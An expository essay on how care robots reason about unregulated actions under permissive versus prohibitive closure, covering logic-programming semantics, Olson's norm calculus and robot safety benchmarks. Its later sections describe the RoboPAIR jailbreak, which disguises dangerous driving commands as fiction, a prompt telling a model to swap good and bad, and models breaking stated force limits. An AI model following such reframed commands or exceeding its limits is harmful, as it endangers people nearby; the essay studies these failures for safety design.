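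In one of the sixteen answer sets, the chair and the heater are permissible and the photograph and the knife are impermissible, as the household wants. But nothing in the program favours that answer set. If the robot acts on whichever one the solver finds first, it may carry the knife past the toddler and leave the heater plugged in, and a change of solver could reverse both. If the robot instead considers all sixteen, it is allowed none of the four actions when a permission must hold in *every* answer set, and all four when a permission from *any* answer set is enough. By picking either rule, the programmer chooses a default in the code that reads the solver's output.

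The well-founded semantics, another way to interpret logic programs, assigns every program a single model in which some statements may remain undefined. For the chair, each conclusion depends on the failure of the other and no other rule settles either, so both remain undefined. All four unregulated actions end up undecided. Governatori (2024) proves a related result in *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable*. When conflicting obligations each depend on the failure of the other, weak permission follows neither in the well-founded model nor in every stable model.

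Answer set programmers often write such loops on purpose. Gupta and colleagues use them to generate possible worlds, so that a program can work out what would follow in each. For the care robot, the loop would be a reasonable way to list the sixteen policies, but a person would still have to choose one.

### "At least one of the corridors is closed"

Suppose the resident moves to a care home and takes the robot along. A nurse, who doesn't remember the details, says that at least one of the two corridors is closed to robots. The programmer stores

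impermissible(east) or impermissible(west).

Under permissive closure, the program looks for a proof that the east corridor is impermissible. It can't find one, because the stored statement would also be true if only the west corridor were closed. For the same reason, it can't prove that the west corridor is impermissible. It therefore concludes that neither corridor is closed, which contradicts what the nurse said. A program that checks one corridor at a time may raise no error, and the robot will use both corridors even though it was told to avoid at least one.

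Reiter gives the general form of this contradiction, using a database that contains only "Pa or Pb". He also proves that it can't arise in a consistent Horn database, one in which no statement joins two or more positive claims with "or". Each prohibition stored for the robot should therefore name a single action.

Under prohibitive closure, the nurse's statement does no such harm. It means that the robot lacks permission for at least one corridor, and if nobody has permitted either, the program correctly keeps the robot out of both. Here, uncertain permissions cause the equivalent problem. If the programmer stores the relative's remark, "the lift or the stairs, I forget which", as a disjunction, closing "permissible" implies that neither route is permitted, although the relative said that one is.

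Answer set programming can store the nurse's statement without contradiction. Eiter and colleagues use the example of Tom, who has broken one hand, though nobody knows which. Their program has one answer set with the left hand broken and another with the right. The program for the corridors likewise has one answer set with the east corridor closed and another with the west closed. If the robot requires a permission to hold in both, it uses neither corridor until someone finds out more. When a nurse later confirms that the east corridor is closed, only one answer set remains, and the permissive rule allows the robot to use the west corridor. Using it may still be a mistake, because "at least one" allows for both being closed.

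### Missing facts and missing norms

The errors so far concern missing or incomplete norms, but a robot may also lack facts. The household's rule about the bathroom is sound:

impermissible(enter) if occupied.

Suppose the bathroom door sensor has failed and the robot has no report that anyone is inside. If the program closes its facts as well as its norms, it treats the missing report as proof that the bathroom is empty. The prohibition then doesn't apply, and under permissive closure the robot walks in on the resident.

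John McCarthy illustrated the problem with a railway crossing, and Eiter and colleagues write his example as two alternative rules. Under "walk if not train", an agent crosses whenever it has no evidence of a train. Under "walk if -train", it crosses only when it can prove that no train is coming. Eiter and colleagues prefer the second rule for critical situations, because a train that the agent hasn't yet perceived can still kill it.

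To separate the effects of the two kinds of closure, suppose the household adds a permission to enter the bathroom when it is empty:

permissible(enter) if -occupied.

The table shows what the robot does when it lacks a fact, such as a report about the bathroom, and when it lacks a norm, as with the chair.

| | Permissive norms | Prohibitive norms |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed facts**: without a report, the bathroom counts as empty | enters the bathroom; may move the chair | enters the bathroom; leaves the chair |
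| **Open facts**: without a report, occupancy is unknown | enters the bathroom; may move the chair | stays out; leaves the chair |

Prohibitive norms don't protect the resident if the facts are closed, because the program derives "empty" from the missing report and then applies the permission to enter an empty bathroom. Open facts don't protect the resident either if the norms are permissive. The program no longer derives that the bathroom is empty, but it still can't prove that the bathroom is occupied. It therefore can't prove that entering is impermissible, so the permissive rule allows the robot to enter.

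A designer who wants to keep permissive norms can rewrite the prohibition. *A Parameterised Hierarchy of Argumentation Semantics for Extended Logic Programming* has a suitable pattern for a school bus at a railway crossing: that paper's cautious rule forbids the driver to cross unless it is established that no train is coming. For the bathroom, the rule becomes

impermissible(enter) if not -occupied.

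Now the robot stays out unless the program can derive that the bathroom is empty. This works only with open facts, because with closed facts the program would derive -occupied from the missing report, and the cautious rule would no longer apply.

The robot also needs a way to find out what it doesn't know. *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates (Extended Version)* (2014) has three rules for the railway crossing. The agent crosses if it can show that the line is clear, waits if it can show that a train is coming, and listens if it can show neither. Similarly, the robot could knock on the bathroom door when it can't tell whether anyone is inside.

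If every fact were left open, the robot would constantly have to knock and ask, so the designer has to decide for each predicate whether to close it. The list of named carers can safely be closed, since the household writes it and anyone missing from it is not a named carer. Occupancy should stay open because it depends on a sensor that may be broken. SocialBot combines open facts with prohibitive norms, and when it has no record of what Karli likes, it answers "I don't know" rather than concluding that she likes nothing.

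### When a new norm arrives

Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding information never removes a conclusion. Conclusions that rest on "not" lack this property. Apt and Bol distinguish between complete information, as in a timetable, where inferring negative conclusions only saves listing them, and incomplete information, where the program may have to withdraw a conclusion when information is added. Permissions derived from the permissive rule can be withdrawn in this way. If the resident says "don't move the furniture", the search for impermissible(move chair) succeeds from then on, and the program no longer derives permissible(move chair).

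The program withdraws the permission automatically only if it rederives the permission each time. Programmers often store results to save computing time. If this program has saved permissible(move chair) as a fact, the saved copy remains despite the new prohibition. The program should therefore discard results that come from a default whenever the norm base changes.

Removing a norm needs similar care. The 2014 paper on program updates gives the example of an agent that records "-train" after a train has gone, and so will cross even though another train may be approaching. The agent should only remove the evidence of the first train. Likewise, if the resident withdraws the rule about furniture, the program should delete the prohibition and let the default apply again. It should store an express permission only if the resident grants one.

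A new norm can also arrive in the middle of a plan. Olson and colleagues make permissibility a precondition, so their program checks it before carrying out a list of actions. Suppose the robot finds no prohibition on moving the chair and lifts it, and the resident then says "don't move the furniture". A single check at the start would let the robot finish the move even though it is no longer permitted. The program has to check again when the norm base changes, or before each further step.

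This problem arises mainly under permissive closure. Under prohibitive closure, a robot that has started a plan has express permission for it. The robot can lose that permission if somebody withdraws or overrides it, or if the permission's conditions no longer hold.

Even an immediate check doesn't determine what the robot should do with the chair it is holding. Carrying it back also counts as moving furniture, and setting it down on the spot may block the doorway. Under prohibitive closure, the robot might not have permission to set it down. The designer therefore needs to give each plan a safe way to stop, and to record permission for stopping that way before the robot lifts anything.

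## How explicit rules override the default and each other

When the resident's husband asks about her prescriptions, the ban on telling visitors about the medical record conflicts with the permission to tell him. A closure rule can't settle this conflict because it only fills in what the program has failed to derive, so the program first has to work out which norm prevails. Olson and colleagues give a calculus for both closures that ranks norms by breadth and date.

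### Breadth and date

A robot that takes instructions in conversation collects statements that contradict each other. Some multi-agent systems resolve such conflicts by rewriting the norms. The calculus instead keeps every statement unchanged, adds a time stamp, and determines which statements still apply to each proposed action.

To compare norms, the program must check whether one behaviour entails another (Olson, 2025, *A Formal Theory of Norms*). For example, to check whether telling someone that Karli has dementia counts as sharing her medical records, it creates a hypothetical listener, temporarily stores the fact that it has told this listener about the dementia, and then queries whether it has shared a medical record of Karli's. The query succeeds because the program's knowledge base lists sharing a dementia record as one kind of sharing a medical record.

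A norm *covers* an action if performing the action entails the norm's behaviour. One norm *subsumes* another if it covers everything the other covers. For example, "Do not share my medical records" subsumes "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking". (The formal definition of "subsume" in both texts prints the entailment the wrong way round, but the proofs use it as described here.)

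Under prohibitive closure, the calculus has one rule with two exceptions:

- Inference Rule 1: an action is permissible if an active permission covers it and no exception defeats that permission.
- Exception 1.1: a later active prohibition subsumes the permission.
- Exception 1.2: an active prohibition, whatever its date, covers the action but does not subsume the permission.

Under permissive closure, it has one rule with a single exception:

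- Inference Rule 2: an action is impermissible if an active prohibition covers it and no exception defeats that prohibition.
- Exception 2.1: the prohibition subsumes a later active permission.

If the inference rule yields nothing, the closure rule supplies the opposite verdict. Obligations count as permissions throughout. When one permission and one prohibition both cover an action, the results are the same under either closure:

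| Breadth of the permission | Permission is later | Prohibition is later |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the prohibition | allowed | forbidden |
| Narrower | allowed | forbidden |
| Broader | forbidden | forbidden |
| Partly overlapping | forbidden | forbidden |

A permission therefore overrides a prohibition only if it is later and no broader. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamic Social Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2025) gives an example with a narrower prohibition. Karli lets an agent share her medical records but forbids it to tell her husband about her prescriptions. The agent answers when her daughter asks about her health records, but when her husband asks whether she takes a particular medicine, Exception 1.2 defeats the permission and the agent refuses. It would refuse even if Karli had given the general permission after the ban, because that permission is broader than the ban.

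### Karli's three statements

In the original example, Karli first says "Do not share my medical records". Under permissive closure, Rule 2 now forbids every disclosure from the records, but the agent may still share information on other topics. Under prohibitive closure, her statement changes nothing yet, because the agent already had no permission to disclose anything.

After she marries, she says that the agent may tell her husband about her prescriptions. Under prohibitive closure, the new permission covers his question about a prescription. Exception 1.1 doesn't apply because the ban is older, and Exception 1.2 doesn't apply because the ban subsumes the permission, so the agent tells him. Under permissive closure, the ban covers his question, but it subsumes the later permission, so Exception 2.1 defeats it and the agent again tells him.

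Her third statement, that the agent must share her health conditions with her children, counts as a permission and works in the same way.

So far the two closures differ only on topics that Karli never mentioned. They should also agree that the agent may not tell a neighbour about her prescriptions. Under prohibitive closure, the agent refuses because no permission covers the disclosure, but under permissive closure its refusal depends entirely on Exception 2.1.

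### A missing condition in Exception 2.1

In the code that Olson prints, a permission defeats a prohibition for a given action and situation if these conditions hold:

- the permission is later than the prohibition
- the facts of the situation entail the permission's context
- the permission's behaviour entails the prohibition's behaviour

None of these conditions restricts the action that the agent is about to perform, which appears only as a variable in the rule's conclusion.

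Suppose the neighbour asks about Karli's prescriptions after her second statement. The ban covers this disclosure, so the program looks for a later permission that the ban subsumes and finds the one about the husband. Olson and colleagues store that permission with the context "Karli has a husband", which is true whoever is asking. All the conditions hold, so the permission defeats the ban, and permissive closure allows the agent to tell the neighbour. The agent could disclose Karli's medical records to anyone else for the same reason, although she permitted disclosure only to her husband.

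Storing the permission with a narrower context would only partly fix the problem. If the context were "the listener is Karli's husband", the ban would still hold for the neighbour, but the husband could learn Karli's diagnosis even though she had permitted sharing only prescriptions.

The repair is one further condition: the action must entail the permission's behaviour, or in other words the permission must cover the action. In the notation of the printed code, where ?b is the action and ?b2 the permission's behaviour, the missing line is

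(entails ?b ?b2).

Exception 1.2 contains this line, with ?b2 standing for the prohibition's behaviour. Exception 1.1 omits it but doesn't need it, because the action falls under the permission and the permission falls under the prohibition, so the action must also fall under the prohibition. In Exception 2.1, the action and the permission both fall under the prohibition, but the action may or may not fall under the permission. For example, telling the neighbour and telling the husband are both ways of sharing medical records, but neither entails the other.

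The table shows what the agent does after all three statements.

| Request | Prohibitive closure | Permissive closure, as printed | Permissive closure, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husband asks about a prescription | tells | tells | tells |
| Child asks about a health condition | tells | tells | tells |
| Husband asks about a diagnosis | refuses | tells | refuses |
| Neighbour asks about a prescription | refuses | tells | refuses |
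| Neighbour asks which tea Karli likes | refuses | tells | tells |

The 2026 paper describes the exceptions only in words. Exception 2.1 requires a later permission that is active in the context and "whose application grounds are subsumed by the prohibition's". Application grounds are the behaviours to which a norm applies, so this wording has the same gap as the code. Exception 1.2, by contrast, explicitly requires the prohibition to cover "the behavior being evaluated". A programmer who followed either text would reproduce the gap, though this does not show whether the running program has it.

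The paper's proofs could not have exposed the fault. Each of its four theorems takes one permission and one prohibition and determines the status of actions that both norms apply to. The faulty rule gives the right answer for these actions but goes wrong for actions that only the prohibition applies to, which the theorems don't cover. The paper proves the theorems only for Rule 1 and states that they carry over to permissive closure, except when the speaker has said nothing.

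Even after the repair, the two rules can give different results for an action that several norms cover. Suppose Karli has forbidden the agent from sharing her medical records and from telling her employer anything about her. Later she permits it to share her vaccination record and to tell her employer whatever the employer needs for a business trip. The employer asks whether she has the vaccination that the trip requires.

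Rule 1 allows the answer only if a single permission survives every prohibition that covers it, and neither permission does. The ban on talking to the employer defeats the vaccination permission, which is not limited to the employer. The ban on sharing medical records defeats the travel permission, which is not limited to medical matters. The agent therefore refuses. Under the repaired Rule 2, different permissions can defeat different prohibitions. The vaccination permission defeats the ban on sharing medical records, and the travel permission defeats the ban on talking to the employer, so the agent answers. Either result is defensible, but a designer who switches closure should expect changes beyond the treatment of unregulated actions.

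### Where breadth and date mislead

The robot treats a reminder as a new rule. If Karli repeats "Do not share my medical records" a month later just to stress it, the repeated ban is newer than her permissions and subsumes both, so her husband and children lose their access under either closure. Before storing a broad prohibition, the robot could list the permissions that the prohibition would override and ask whether the speaker wants to withdraw them.

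Conditions cause a less visible problem. The calculus compares only behaviours, so a condition in a norm's context doesn't make the norm rank as narrower. The household's bathroom rule forbids entering the bathroom in the context "someone is inside". Suppose the resident later tells the robot "you may enter the bathroom", thinking of the weekly clean. When somebody is inside, both norms apply to the same behaviour, so the later one wins and the robot may walk in. If the rule had instead forbidden the behaviour "entering the bathroom while someone is inside", it would be narrower than the permission and would prevail. Builders should therefore either write such conditions into the behaviour or compare contexts as well.

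The calculus also extends a permission to every more specific way of carrying it out, as the open reading does. If the robot may tell the husband about prescriptions, it may do so in a crowded waiting room, unless somebody has forbidden that. An earlier version of the calculus, which Olson describes in the same dissertation, does not infer these more specific permissions when someone states an exception to a prohibition. Olson admits that the stronger inference will sometimes be wrong, but considers it reasonably safe because people can clarify what they meant. This is true of most household tasks, but with medical information, the clarification may come after the robot has already disclosed it in front of other people.

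Finally, the ranking depends on the robot's general knowledge. In the example with Karli's daughter and husband, the agent refuses the husband only because it knows that naming the medicine reveals a prescription. Without that knowledge, it would conclude that the general permission covers the disclosure and the ban does not, so it would tell him. Prohibitive closure would not prevent this, because the agent has an express permission.

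### The SocialBot experiment

Olson and colleagues tested the calculus in SocialBot, the dialogue agent that answers "Sorry I can't say" when it lacks permission. It runs on Microsoft Teams and learns which foods, drinks and academic subjects its users like. Each user tells it in English what it may pass on, and other users can then ask it about that user.

Collecting every kind of conflict from real conversations would have taken a long time, so the researchers built 1,536 artificial dialogues. In each one, a user states two preferences and two privacy norms, and a second user then asks what the first one likes. They wrote the correct answer for each dialogue by hand. In one dialogue, Plato says that he likes juice and soda. He tells SocialBot not to share his preferences about drinks with Socrates, then that it may share his preferences about juice. Socrates asks what Plato likes, and the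 correct answer is "I can't say".

SocialBot gave the correct answer in all 1,536 dialogues. Because it follows fixed rules, comparing this result with guessing is not useful, even though the chance of guessing every answer correctly from five possible responses is effectively zero, at (1/5)^1,536. The result is better evidence that the programmers implemented Rule 1 correctly and that the language component interpreted the sentences correctly than that the rule captures what people mean. In the dialogue with Plato, for example, the ban concerns a particular listener, while the later permission concerns a narrower topic. Plato may well have meant to let Socrates hear about the juice, but the hand-written label follows the calculus, which resolves partial overlaps in favour of the prohibition.

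The experiment covered a single action, sharing a preference, in fairly restricted English. Each dialogue contained two norms, so Karli's three statements and the disagreement about her employer both fall outside what it tested. SocialBot ran only under prohibitive closure, so the experiment never used Rule 2 or its faulty exception. A few dialogues under permissive closure, with a question that only the ban covers, would have revealed the fault.

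### Sea Watch 3

The calculus always reaches a verdict, partly because it considers only one person's norms and treats that person's duties as permissions. Rules from different authorities can impose opposite duties, and the later rule need not be the more important one. Governatori takes an example from a real dispute. In 2019 the Sea Watch 3, a ship run by a non-governmental organisation, was on a mission to rescue migrants in the Mediterranean. The Italian government issued a decree banning it from such rescues in the Italian contiguous zone. Governatori represents the situation with three rules:

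- A ship near a vessel in distress must assist it.
- The Sea Watch 3 must not assist migrants in the Italian contiguous zone.
- A ship that is permitted not to assist must alert the authorities and keep clear of the rescue area.

Suppose a migrant boat is in distress in the zone and the Sea Watch 3 is nearby. The duty to assist and the duty not to assist conflict, and the rules rank neither above the other. Whether the ship must keep clear depends on whether this deadlock permits it not to assist. If the deadlock means that the ship has no duty to assist, it is weakly permitted not to assist, so it must keep clear and breaks a rule by staying. If no permission follows from the deadlock, the rule about keeping clear doesn't apply, and the ship may stay.

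Governatori proves that several standard ways of interpreting such rules yield no weak permission here. The conflict takes two rules to express:

O(assist) if not O(not assist)

O(not assist) if not O(assist)

These rules form the same kind of loop as the two closure rules in one program. Two unconditional duties wouldn't work, because the program also contains a constraint that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, and it would then have no stable model at all. Weak permission has its usual definition:

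weakly permitted(x) if not O(not x).

The program has two stable models. In one, the ship must assist, so assisting is weakly permitted and refraining is not. In the other, it must refrain, so refraining is weakly permitted and assisting is not. A *sceptical* reasoner accepts only what holds in every stable model. The two models share no duty or weak permission, so the sceptical reasoner derives none.

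The reasoner derives no weak permission, even though weak permission is meant to be only the absence of a contrary duty and the reasoner has derived no duty. This happens because the program evaluates "not" inside each model, where one of the duties always holds. The reasoner compares the models only afterwards, when the absence of a derived duty can no longer produce a permission.

Under the well-founded semantics, both duties are undefined, so both weak permissions are too. Governatori proves a similar result for formal argumentation, where rules produce arguments that attack one another. Its *grounded* semantics starts with the arguments that nothing attacks and adds those that they defend. In the bare conflict, the arguments for the two duties attack each other, and each also attacks the weak permission to do the opposite. Every argument is attacked, so the semantics accepts none. The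 theorem covers any rule set in this framework where two applicable rules impose opposite duties.

### Strong and weak permission in defeasible logic

Defeasible logic, in which a rule's conclusion holds unless another rule defeats it, treats the deadlock differently. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, one rule forbids vehicles to enter a park, and another requires them to enter in an emergency. If an ambulance arrives during an emergency and nobody has ranked the rules, each blocks the other. In this logic, entering is then neither obligatory nor forbidden, so both entering and staying out are weakly permitted.

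Their system has separate rules for obligations and permissions, together with a *superiority relation*, a list of which rules are stronger than which. In its simplest form, without their additional machinery for ranked alternatives, it works as follows:

- An action is obligatory if an applicable rule requires it and every applicable rule against it loses to a stronger applicable rule for it. Only an obligation can overcome a permission to do the opposite.
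- An action is strongly permitted if an applicable rule expressly permits it and every applicable rule that forbids it loses to a stronger applicable rule for it.
- An action is weakly permitted if the logic can show that its prohibition is not provable.

Every strongly permitted action is also weakly permitted, but an action can be only weakly permitted even when a norm expressly permits it. For example, the rule against telling visitors about the medical record conflicts with the permission to tell the husband about prescriptions. If the builder ranks the permission higher, telling him is strongly permitted. If the builder forgets to rank the two, the permission still blocks the prohibition but can't override it, so telling him is only weakly permitted. A robot under permissive closure would then answer him, while one under prohibitive closure would refuse, even though the household has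 expressly allowed telling him.

Governatori and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds all provable and refutable obligations and strong permissions in linear time, O(S), where S is the number of rules plus the number of times a basic statement or its negation occurs in them. Weak permissions follow from the refuted obligations without further computation. Doubling the size of the norm base therefore roughly doubles the work, which matters for a robot that has to recheck its norms in the middle of a plan. The speed depends partly on a simple language without variables, so a rule about all visitors needs a separate copy for each visitor. The system also has no test like the one for dementia records, and people have to enter the rankings themselves, whereas Olson's calculus computes them from breadth and date.

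Defeasible logic and grounded semantics handle unresolved conflicts differently. Defeasible logic uses what Governatori and Rotolo (2023) call ambiguity blocking. When two duties conflict and neither prevails, the program treats it as established that neither duty holds, and other rules can build on that result. Grounded semantics corresponds to ambiguity propagation, in which the uncertainty spreads to everything that depends on the conflict.

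Blocking leaves the Sea Watch 3 with no duty to assist and no duty to refrain. The rule about keeping clear still doesn't apply as worded above, because in this version of defeasible logic only an express permission satisfies a condition that mentions permission. The rule does apply if its condition is worded "a ship with no duty to assist". Oddly, the ship is then weakly permitted both to assist and to refrain, but because it may refrain, it must keep clear, and keeping clear in practice rules out assisting.

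Governatori concludes from the theorem that approaches using the well-founded, grounded or sceptical stable semantics can't properly model deontic reasoning. The theorem is sound, but that conclusion depends on whether a blocked duty should count as no duty, and the ship's case gives little support for saying that it should. Under propagation the reasoner leaves the matter open, which seems a fair description of a ship caught between maritime law and a government decree. But lawyers sometimes need to draw further conclusions from a deadlock. *Deontic Argumentation* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2025) proposes a new semantics for argumentation meant to support weak permission in such cases.

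An Italian tribunal later held that international maritime law prevailed over the decree in this case. In defeasible logic, the ruling adds one entry to the superiority relation. The duty to assist then becomes provable, the weak permission to refrain disappears, and there is no reason for the ship to keep clear.

### A fire door with two rules

Suppose the care home's fire rule requires the robot to open the exit door when the smoke alarm sounds, and a ward rule requires it to keep that door shut while a resident who tends to wander is in the corridor. The alarm sounds while she is there, and nobody has ranked the rules.

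| Reasoning method | Permissive closure | Prohibitive closure |
|---|---|---|
| Calculus of Olson and colleagues | follows whichever rule is later | follows whichever rule is later |
| Defeasible logic | may open the door or leave it shut | leaves it shut |
| Well-founded or sceptical stable semantics | depends on how the program reads an undecided result | leaves it shut |

In the calculus, both rules concern opening the door, so only their dates matter. A ward rule from last week overrides a fire rule from last year. If the fire rule is later, the robot is allowed but not required to open the door, and another part of its program has to propose doing so.

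In defeasible logic with permissive closure, the fire rule alone would forbid leaving the door shut, and the ward rule alone would forbid opening it. When the two rules conflict, neither action is forbidden, and the robot's planner may choose on grounds as trivial as battery use. Under the well-founded or sceptical stable semantics, a robot that acts unless it has derived a prohibition may open the door, while one that acts only on a derived permission leaves it shut.

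Under prohibitive closure, the robot needs permission to open the door. The fire rule's duty to open it would normally count as permission, but the ward rule has blocked that duty. Refraining needs no permission, so the ward rule prevails. Outside Olson's calculus, the same would happen in any unresolved conflict between a duty to act and a duty to refrain, however much harm the inaction causes.

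The closure rule shouldn't decide cases where one applicable rule requires an action, another forbids it, and neither outranks the other. The program can check for these conflicts before applying the closure rule. If it finds one during most household tasks, the robot can stop and ask which rule to follow. During a fire alarm there may be nobody to ask, so the care home has to check for conflicts when it enters the rules and rank the conflicting rules then.

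## Robots that may do whatever is not forbidden

Many robot programs use norms as a filter. A person or a planner proposes an action, and the program looks for a reason to reject it. If the program finds none, the robot goes ahead, which amounts to permissive closure.

### Refusing a command

Researchers at Tufts University built such a filter into DIARC, their software architecture for robots that take spoken instructions. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions for accepting a command. The robot must know how to do the task, be physically able to do it, and be free to do it now. Its social role must oblige it to obey this person, and the task must not violate a norm. One rule combines the last two conditions:

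goal(a) if O(a) and not P(not a).

The robot adopts a task as a goal if it has a duty to do the task and the program finds no permission to leave it undone. Both conditions are needed because the program derives permissions to refrain separately, as exceptions to the duty to obey.

The robot has a duty to do what a supervisor wishes, except for tasks reserved for an administrator. Its permission to refrain comes only from the principle that any agent may refrain from an unsafe action, meaning one that could harm someone, including the robot. The robot accepts a supervisor's order if no rule marks the action as unsafe, so the program applies permissive closure to supervisors' commands. It refuses the same order from a person without that role, but only because it has no duty to obey them.

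In the demonstration, a person told a small humanoid robot at the edge of a surface to walk forward. The program had no information about the edge, so the command passed the norm check. Only a check outside the norms kept the robot from walking off. The walking routine switched on the sonar, found no support ahead and stopped. It stored this finding, so when the person repeated the command, the norm check rejected it as unsafe. The person then said "I will catch you", which the program treated as an exception, and the robot walked on the next command.

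*Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) is a later proposal for the same architecture, in which the program compares each planned action with stored scenes and retrieves up to three similar ones. If the closest scene is morally acceptable, the robot proceeds. Otherwise the program changes the plan and checks again. In the paper's example, a robot is about to bring someone a knife. The closest scene is an attack from behind with a baseball bat, with a similarity score of 0.4465, so the program adds a spoken warning. The closest scene is then a cook who warns people while passing with a hot saucepan, and the robot may go ahead. In the first comparison, a scene of surprising someone with flowers scored 0.4285. If it had scored slightly higher than the baseball bat attack, the robot would have approached with the knife unannounced.

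The paper leaves open what happens to an action that resembles nothing in memory. The algorithm sets no minimum similarity, so a remote match counts as much as a close one. If the search returns no scene at all, the paper's two descriptions of the check give different results. The prose requires only that similar situations "are not morally unacceptable", which is trivially true when there are none, so the action passes. The printed algorithm requires an acceptable match, so the action fails.

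### Learning what belongs to whom

Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That’s Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, state their default outright: "Actions not explicitly forbidden were assumed to be allowed." Their Baxter robot learns prohibitions from direct instructions and from corrections. One such norm is

forbid trash if ownedBy any,

which means that the robot must not throw away anything that somebody owns. The robot is often unsure about ownership, so its prohibitions come with probabilities. If it is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, it spares the wallet only if 0.75 is above a threshold that the user has set.

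Tan and colleagues tested the system in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks. Three people owned five blocks each, and nobody owned the other five. Three norms prohibited the robot from throwing away owned blocks, picking up the second person's blocks, and collecting red ones. Three actions and 20 blocks give 60 combinations, of which 35 are allowed on average. A robot that assumes everything is allowed therefore classifies 58.3% of them correctly, which the researchers report as the baseline.

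They then told the robot to collect all the blocks, or to throw them all away, except where a norm prevented it. A robot that never learned any norms would make 8.75 mistakes on average when collecting and 15 when throwing away. The learning robot made 6.30 and 6.32, counting both wrong actions and wrong refusals. Somebody still had to correct it on almost a third of the blocks. In a home, the first correction may come only when the robot is about to throw away something valuable, such as a family photograph.

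### Written rules for language models

A robot run by a language model can take its rules in ordinary English. Google DeepMind calls a list of such rules a robot constitution. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) compares 339 of them on ASIMOV, a benchmark built from everyday scenes, hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. The benchmark pairs each situation with instructions, and the score is how often the model agrees with people about whether an instruction is undesirable.

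The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the list, the situation and the instruction in a prompt, and asked it to answer true or false to whether the instruction "directly violate[s] the constitution". This wording builds in permissive closure, because an instruction that no rule covers doesn't violate the list, so the literal answer is "false" and the robot may act.

One of the lists consisted of the sentence "There are no rules to follow", which nothing can violate. With this list, the model agreed with people on 64.8% of the instructions. When the researchers gave it no list and asked whether the instruction was undesirable, it agreed on 83.6%. The model evidently used its own judgment at least some of the time, rather than applying the empty list literally. When the researchers told it to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying its constitution, its score with the empty list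 fell to 37.7%, although the list forbids nothing in either case.

A smaller test used seven dangerous driving commands from an attack called RoboPAIR, which tricks the model controlling a robot into issuing harmful commands. With the same extra safety prompting each time, Gemini caught all seven when asked whether they were undesirable. It caught one when checking them against the empty list, five with a four-law version of Asimov's laws of robotics, and all seven with some of the generated constitutions. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that asking a model to check commands against a list can make it overlook dangers it would otherwise report.

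The most successful constitution had 128 rules and about 298,000 characters. It scored 87.7% in the normal condition and 80.9% with good and bad reversed, for an average of 84.3%. In the normal condition it scored only about four points higher than the model did without a constitution, so it helped mostly by protecting against a model with corrupted values. Sermanet and colleagues point out that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the model without a constitution, because "undesirable" is vaguer than "violates the constitution".

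A model may also break a rule it has. ASIMOV-2.0, the successor benchmark introduced in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), includes stated limits for a particular robot body, such as how much force it may use. According to *ARC* (2026), every major model in that study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, broke such limits at least 30% of the time. Those models are now more than a year old. *Inspect Robots* (2026) tested six newer models on four unsafe instructions. One was to mutilate a human-shaped object, which four of the models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused to do in most trials.

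### The case for the default

Harmless actions vastly outnumber harmful ones. Tan and colleagues want a robot that throws away an empty soda can but keeps a cherished photograph, without anyone listing permissions for every object. The kitchen scenes in ASIMOV include instructions to move a wooden spoon, open a cabinet and check the microwave timer. No household would write a permission for each of these, and a robot that waited for one would be of little use. Permissive closure also lets the robot cope with situations that nobody foresaw, such as a new chair blocking a doorway or a heater that smells of burning.

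The argument is weaker in a small world. In the block simulation, three permissions would have been as short as the three prohibitions: the robot may throw away unowned blocks, pick up blocks that aren't the second person's, and collect blocks that aren't red. Prohibitions have an advantage only where harmless actions are too varied to describe in a few general terms, as in a home.

But the harmful actions in a home are varied too. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on a later robot model, describes the commonsense constraints of human surroundings as "innumerable". For example, a robot must not put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. Prohibitions can be few compared with harmless actions and still be too many to write down. The default keeps a robot useful because it allows harmless actions without listing them, but the robot's safety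 depends on which prohibitions are missing.

### How the default fails

Under permissive closure, the care robot photographs the visitor and carries the knife past the toddler because the norms that should forbid these actions are missing. The program raises no error, and the log entry for the photograph looks just like the one for the chair. The household learns that a norm is missing when the visitor complains or the toddler is hurt.

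Sometimes a norm forbids an action that the program describes in different terms. Suppose the household has forbidden the robot to tell visitors about the medical record, and a visitor asks it to read out a letter from the hospital. The planner calls this action "read letter aloud", and no prohibition mentions letters. Olson's test for whether one behaviour entails another would catch this only if the program had information about the letter's contents. Language models recognise many such redescriptions but can also be misled by them. In one RoboPAIR example, the command to accelerate into an intersection came as part of a car chase in a thriller. Without a constitution or extra safety prompting, Gemini identified nothing undesirable in it, and its only criticism was a lack of suspense. Sermanet and colleagues add that no constitution can help a robot that receives only text and is ordered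 to deliver a bomb described as a cake. In these cases the log records an innocent action even though the household sees the robot break a rule it was supposed to have.

Harm can also come from a combination of steps that are each harmless. In Matthias Scheutz's example, a robot standing behind a chef may lift a knife or walk forward, but it shouldn't do both (*Why robots need to be able to say ‘No’*, Robohub, 2016). A filter that checks each step against the scene as it was at the start would allow both steps. *PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan that turns on a burner and then puts napkins beside the stove. By the time the napkins catch fire, the robot may have moved on to another task, and no single entry in its log looks wrong.

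Chen and colleagues trained two small models to judge a whole plan together with a picture of the surroundings. They used 13,692 plans, which three AI judges had labelled by majority vote. Human experts checked a random 1% of these and agreed with the vote in 96.0% of cases. On 1,992 further plans, half of them unsafe, the larger model was right 87.15% of the time, which is far better than guessing but still means it misjudged about one plan in eight. It also checks only for physical danger, so its task doesn't include detecting plans that breach a resident's privacy by combining two harmless facts about them.

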